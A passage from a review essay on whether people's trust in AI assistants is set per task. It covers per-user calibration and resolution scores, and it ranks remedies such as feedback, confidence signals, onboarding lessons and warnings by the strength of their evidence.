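Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. The evidence comes almost entirely from the email task. On the other four tasks, average trust stayed between 3.80 and 3.95, although the tasks ranged from finding a date to checking graded work. Averages this similar could mean that each student trusted the agent equally on all four tasks, or that some students trusted its schedules more and others its recommendations. Only the individual ratings could show which is true.

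According to the researchers, the email stood out because the agent couldn't take it back and another person would read it. They considered the assignment check riskier, yet students trusted the agent with it much more, so the stakes alone don't explain the low trust. A student could look at the chosen file before submitting it, whereas the agent sent the email without showing it to anyone. All 20 students mentioned this. One had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

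But students also rated the agent's work on the email lowest, by at least 0.6 points, so doubts about its competence could account for some of the lost trust. The wish for approval is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because it was about 2 points higher for the email than for the other tasks, a much larger gap than the one in rated success. A factorial experiment that included emails the agent could recall and emails it couldn't, all equally well written, would help to separate the two explanations. The email was also always the second task, and a different version of the agent might have shown a draft first.

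A low trust rating for the email task is ambiguous, because a student may be confident that the agent writes good emails and still refuse to let it send one without reading it first. Asking separately how likely the agent was to write a good email and whether the student would let it send one would have distinguished confidence in the agent from willingness to let it act alone.

Among larger surveys, *Large Language Models in the UK* found that trust differed between people and between topics. Topics are broader than tasks, though. For example, someone may trust a chatbot to explain a legal term but not to draft her will.

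### Scoring each user's calibration and resolution

A researcher who knows how accurate an assistant is on each task can score each user separately. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of grammar requests, 80% of travel requests and 50% of tax questions, an average of 75%. Four users say how often they expect it to be right.

| User | Grammar | Travel | Tax | Average | Average gap | Resolution |
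|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 17 points | 0 |
| Ivo | 75% | 60% | 30% | 55% | 20 points | 1 |
| Jun | 90% | 80% | 55% | 75% | 3 points | 0.79 |
| Kim | 55% | 75% | 95% | 75% | 30 points | −0.86 |

The average gap measures calibration task by task. It is the distance between what the user expects and the true accuracy, ignoring the direction and averaged over the tasks. Resolution is the slope of the user's expectations against the true accuracies, so it shows how many points her trust rises for each point of extra reliability. For Jun, the researcher takes each expectation's distance from his average (15, 5 and −20) and each accuracy's distance from the assistant's average (20, 5 and −25). She multiplies them in pairs, adds the results and divides by the sum of the squared accuracy distances:

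(15 × 20 + 5 × 5 + 20 × 25) / (20² + 5² + 25²) = 825 / 1,050 = 0.79

If asked how often the assistant is right overall, Hana, Jun and Kim would all correctly answer 75%. But Hana makes no distinction between tasks, Jun is nearly right about each one, and Kim has them in reverse order. Ivo is the only one whose overall answer is wrong, but he is also the only one whose trust follows the assistant's strengths exactly.

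Keeping the two scores separate is useful because they measure different faults. The average squared gap between expectation and accuracy is the sum of the square of the user's overall error, (1 − resolution)² times the variance of the accuracies, and a remainder for expectations that don't lie on a straight line when plotted against accuracy. Ivo's 400 comes entirely from his overall error of 20 points, so he needs to raise all his expectations. Hana's 350 comes entirely from her lack of resolution, so she needs to learn which tasks the assistant does well.

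Neither score measures how well people decide. Suppose all four would be right 58% of the time alone, and they delegate whenever they expect the assistant to do better. Ivo and Jun keep the tax questions and get 78% right overall. Hana delegates everything and gets 75%. Kim keeps the grammar questions, delegates the tax questions and gets 63%. Ivo therefore does better than Hana, even though his average gap is larger.

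The scores depend on how well the researcher measures the assistant's accuracy on each task. If she tests it on 20 tax questions and its true accuracy is 80%, her estimate will typically be off by about 9 points. Such errors tend to make users' resolution look lower than it is. She also needs to test the kinds of questions her users ask, since an assistant may be much better at questions about standard deductions than at those about scholarships from abroad. Three tasks are enough for an example, but a real study needs more, because with only three, one careless answer could reverse a user's slope.

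People can reason well and still score low. At the start of each task in the three-task experiment, participants' resolution was close to zero, but they had no way of knowing which tasks the assistant would do well.

### When one score is enough

An overall score is the right measure when the question is about people in general or about the assistant as a whole. For example, a company may want to know whether an update has made its users more trusting, or a government may want to know whether older people trust chatbots less than younger people do. Differences between tasks are mostly a distraction here, and a scale with several items will usually be more reliable than a single rating. However, a change in the overall score can hide items that moved in opposite directions. Yankouskaya and colleagues give the example of users who come to think a model is more accurate but less careful with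 their privacy, and recommend looking at the separate items too.

Some properties, such as data security, also belong to the whole service. If a company stores every conversation on the same servers under the same rules, the student has little reason to trust it with her essays but not her tax return, except that a leak of the tax return would hurt more. One question about data security is therefore enough for both tasks.

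Overall trust may also predict whether people will use a system at all. In the first two studies of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the technology they had read about. But people answered the questions about trust and intentions in one sitting, about an imaginary situation, and the researchers caution that intentions are not behaviour.

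Studies of carryover need both kinds of measure. Measuring general trust before the first task helps a researcher separate carryover from general optimism, but she can't detect carryover at all without separate measures for each task. The three-statement scale takes only a few seconds, so she could use it at the start and then ask for a stated chance before each task. She should also vary the order of the tasks, which Pochampally and colleagues did not do.

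As in the smart-home experiment, asking about each task separately may itself make people's trust more specific. A researcher can test for this by questioning one group about every task and another only about the last, then comparing their answers and choices on that last task. If the two groups differ, the questionnaire caused some of the specificity in the first group's trust.

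## What helps people keep separate expectations for separate tasks?

People rely on an AI more sensibly when they quickly learn which of its answers were right, and when weak answers look different from strong ones. Teaching people in advance where an AI fails has worked in some experiments and not in others. General warnings mostly make people rely on it less, whether it is right or wrong. Most of these experiments tested one kind of task at a time, so they are only indirect evidence of how to stop trust from spreading between tasks.

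### Rules about when to use the AI

A user who can't remember everything her assistant does well and badly can turn it into a rule, such as using the assistant for commas but not for tax. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested a formal version of this idea with a program that detects abusive comments. Of the 240 online workers in the study, 180 could search for a word, see how the program had classified comments containing it, and list the word if the program seemed reliable on those comments. The program could then flag only comments containing a listed word.

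With these lists, a larger share of the flagged comments were abusive than when the program worked alone, both on Wikipedia, where the program had learned from similar comments, and on Reddit, where it hadn't. But moderators already have a simpler tool, which flags every comment containing a chosen word. The other 60 workers chose words for that tool without seeing the program's classifications. Lists combined with the program beat the simpler tool on Wikipedia but not on Reddit.

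The workers' choices also show how a rule can fail in a new setting. On both sites, more than half of the workers who saw the program's classifications listed the same swear word. It is a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia, but people on Reddit often use it harmlessly. A student who decides that her assistant is good at explaining rules could make a similar mistake if it explains grammar rules well but not tax rules.

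### Lessons about weak spots

Someone who knows the AI well can also write the rules and teach them to users. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They recorded when untrained people relied on an AI, and an algorithm looked for groups of cases where people relied on it too much or too little. A language model then described each group, and new participants studied the descriptions before starting work.

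The training improved people's accuracy when they used an AI to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. Trained participants were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for untrained ones. On exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, the training made no difference (74.4% against 75.0%). Some participants got no training but saw advice on each question about whether to use the AI. They scored 69.8% and took about six seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

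Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that users' accuracy was the wrong measure of what they had learned. People working alone got only 53% of the exam questions right, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5. A user who learns that the AI is right only 40% of the time on some subject should still take its answer if she would otherwise have to guess among four options, so what she has learned won't improve her score.

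Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting where it would fail. Of these tests, this one is closest to the problem of carryover, because people judged the same AI on questions about many subjects.

But everyone saw the same questions twice, and no group repeated them without the lessons. People also improved a great deal on questions that none of the lessons covered, so something other than the lessons' content probably contributed to the gain. Lessons meant to make trust more specific can also create new carryover. People got worse on four subjects. Their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because they applied lessons about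 other subjects to these questions.

Lessons about a model's weaknesses also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues sorted school maths problems by skill and looked for skills where a model failed at least one problem in three. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes. GPT-4o, a later model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who switched models would have had to forget most of what she had learned about GPT-3.5, and a warning about GPT-4o's one weak skill would have missed nearly nine in ten of its mistakes. Both models are now old, but the same problem will arise whenever a new model's remaining mistakes are scattered across many topics.

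### Warnings

Putting a warning under every answer takes much less work. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o: a disclaimer, highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and guidance that didn't state the answer. The 400 participants solved two logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing the advice.

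The warnings reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling when to follow the model, and only on the logic problems. Withholding the answer helped people stick to their own judgement when they should, but they took much longer. So a remedy that works on one task may not work on the next, even with the same people and the same model.

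A warning could do less damage if only people who trust the AI too much received it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among users with low trust, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among those with high trust. This method requires a current measure of the user's trust. A student who trusts the assistant on grammar but not on tax would have to report her trust again each time she changed the subject, or she would get the wrong kind of explanation.

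### Confidence signals on each answer

If an assistant accurately showed how likely each answer was to be right, users wouldn't need to remember its strengths. A student who saw 95% beside a comma correction and 50% beside a tax deadline could treat the two differently without having any opinion of how well the assistant handles tax questions.

Language models have some of the information people need to keep separate expectations for separate tasks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that three models assigned internally to their own answers. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, they found that the model had assigned the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared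 with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence changed to match. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation based on selected ratings, and nobody used an assistant whose wording matched its probability throughout. The result also concerns what people believed, not what they did. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are out of date, so the size of the gap may have changed.

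There is better evidence on how other signs of a weak answer affect behaviour. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Users can check a source on any subject, though they need time to do it and have to understand what they find.

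### Can people learn to correct a misleading signal?

An AI that shows 90% confidence may be right much less often than that. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to allow for this. Its 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour an AI judged more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours were equally numerous, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer.

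The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant something different in each.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant a right answer | 42% | 69% |

People took about nine minutes to learn to correct for an AI's confidence when it was too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder. 44% of the people who were shown it never learned to use it well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

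Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula:

log-odds of expected accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the AI's confidence

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The number b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each answer, both numbers change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. In the group whose AI was overconfident, b started at 0.62, so people expected an answer given with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. If that answer was wrong, b fell to about 0.32 and the expectation fell to 58%. By the end, b was −1.9 and the expectation was 13%, which was much more accurate because this AI was almost never right at 50% confidence.

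The conditions were unusually good for learning. Feedback was immediate, and the AI's confidence was a clearer signal than most chatbots give. Someone who used it perfectly could have been right 97% of the time.

Li and Steyvers didn't test whether the correction would carry over to another task, where it could do harm. Suppose that when an assistant shows 70% confidence, it is right 90% of the time on grammar but only 50% of the time on tax. A student who has learned from grammar to read 70% as 90% will overestimate the chance that a tax answer is right by 40 points, compared with 20 points if she had taken the 70% literally.

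People probably carry such corrections over to some extent. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the AI's confident mistakes on one type of question also lowered people's bets on the other type. Developers who add confidence signals therefore need to make sure that 70% confidence means the same thing on every task, and to check again after each update.

### Feedback on results

Jones and colleagues found that people followed reliable advisers more than unreliable ones only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. This feedback can also mislead people. On the final question of the third experiment, every adviser argued for a wrong answer, and participants started out about 95% sure of the right one. Feedback protected people from the adviser with a bad record, but more people followed the good adviser into a mistake (67%, compared with 38% without feedback).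 It was reasonable to trust that adviser after four right answers. A user who has checked an assistant's work on hundreds of commas could come to accept a bad answer about tax in the same way.

Without feedback, people's stated opinions can become more accurate while their behaviour stays the same. In the second experiment, students who never learned the right answers rated the adviser that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). But on the final question, 89% followed the adviser that was always wrong and 90% followed the one that was always right. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have seen signs that students had partly noticed the problem, but not that they still followed the wrong advice.

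Seeing more answers is not enough either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions without learning which were correct, and their trust did not become better calibrated as they went on. The researchers also tried five introductions to the system. Only the one showing that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's assessment reliably affected calibration on individual cases.

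Even full feedback doesn't prevent carryover at the start of a new task. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues saw the correct answer to every question, but they formed their first expectation of the travel task before seeing any results for it. Even with feedback, people may still not judge several functions separately. In the drone experiments, one inaccurate drone lowered trust in the accurate ones.

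### Testing tasks that the user has written off

A student who never asks the assistant about tax gets no feedback on how well it handles the subject. In Gans's model, a user in this position can miss an improvement indefinitely, so an occasional prompt to try the assistant again should help. The closest field evidence is indirect. Startups that heard how other firms used AI found more uses for it themselves, but they received examples, not just a reminder to experiment.

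She could test the assistant with five tax questions whose answers she already knows. If it is now right 90% of the time, it has a 92% chance of getting at least four right. If it is still right only 35% of the time, the chance is 5%. Five questions are therefore enough to reveal a large improvement, but not to tell 90% from 80%, since an assistant that is right 80% of the time would also get at least four right 74% of the time. The questions she can answer herself may also be easier than the ones she needs help with, in which case the test will make the assistant look better than it is.

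### Separate or less human-like assistants

Biswas and colleagues recommend visibly different settings and separate reliability indicators for different kinds of work, but they didn't test either. In the smart-home experiment, using four voices instead of one changed people's trust ratings but had no significant effect on which functions they used. Presenting an AI as a "black box" made people less likely to use it for everything, but only one of two samples became better at choosing when to use it.

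Specialist assistants would help most if they had different abilities, for example if the tax assistant could search current tax law and the grammar assistant couldn't. If they are one model under several names, users may miss a weakness that all of them share. The name "tax assistant" could also make people trust its tax answers more without making the answers more accurate.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

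This ranking gives more weight to experiments that measured behavior, used language models and found the same result more than once. Feedback ranks first because Jones and colleagues found its effect when they compared two experiments, and again within a third that assigned feedback at random.

| Rank | Remedy | Effect on beliefs or stated trust | Effect on correct reliance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
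| 1 | Quick feedback | Beliefs follow the AI's record more closely | Protects against bad advisers, but not against a good one's mistakes | Someone has to supply the right answers |
| 2 | Sources and confidence signals | Confidence follows the wording of an answer | Sources reduce reliance on wrong answers; matched wording is untested in use | Time to check sources; signals need retesting after updates |
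| 3 | Rules and lessons about weak spots | Better predictions of failure in a small study | Gains on photographs and comments, none on exam questions | Effort to learn; lessons go out of date |
| 4 | Explanations fitted to the user's trust | They respond to trust and needn't change it | Fewer errors of both kinds in one study | Users must keep reporting their trust |
| 5 | General warnings | People sometimes grow more confident after a wrong decision | Less use of bad advice, but also of good advice | Lost good advice and, in one version, much more time |
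| 6 | Prompts to try more tasks | Supported mainly by theory | Indirect evidence from startups | Time spent on failed attempts |
| 7 | Separate or less human-like assistants | Ratings change | Mixed results | Shared faults become harder to see |
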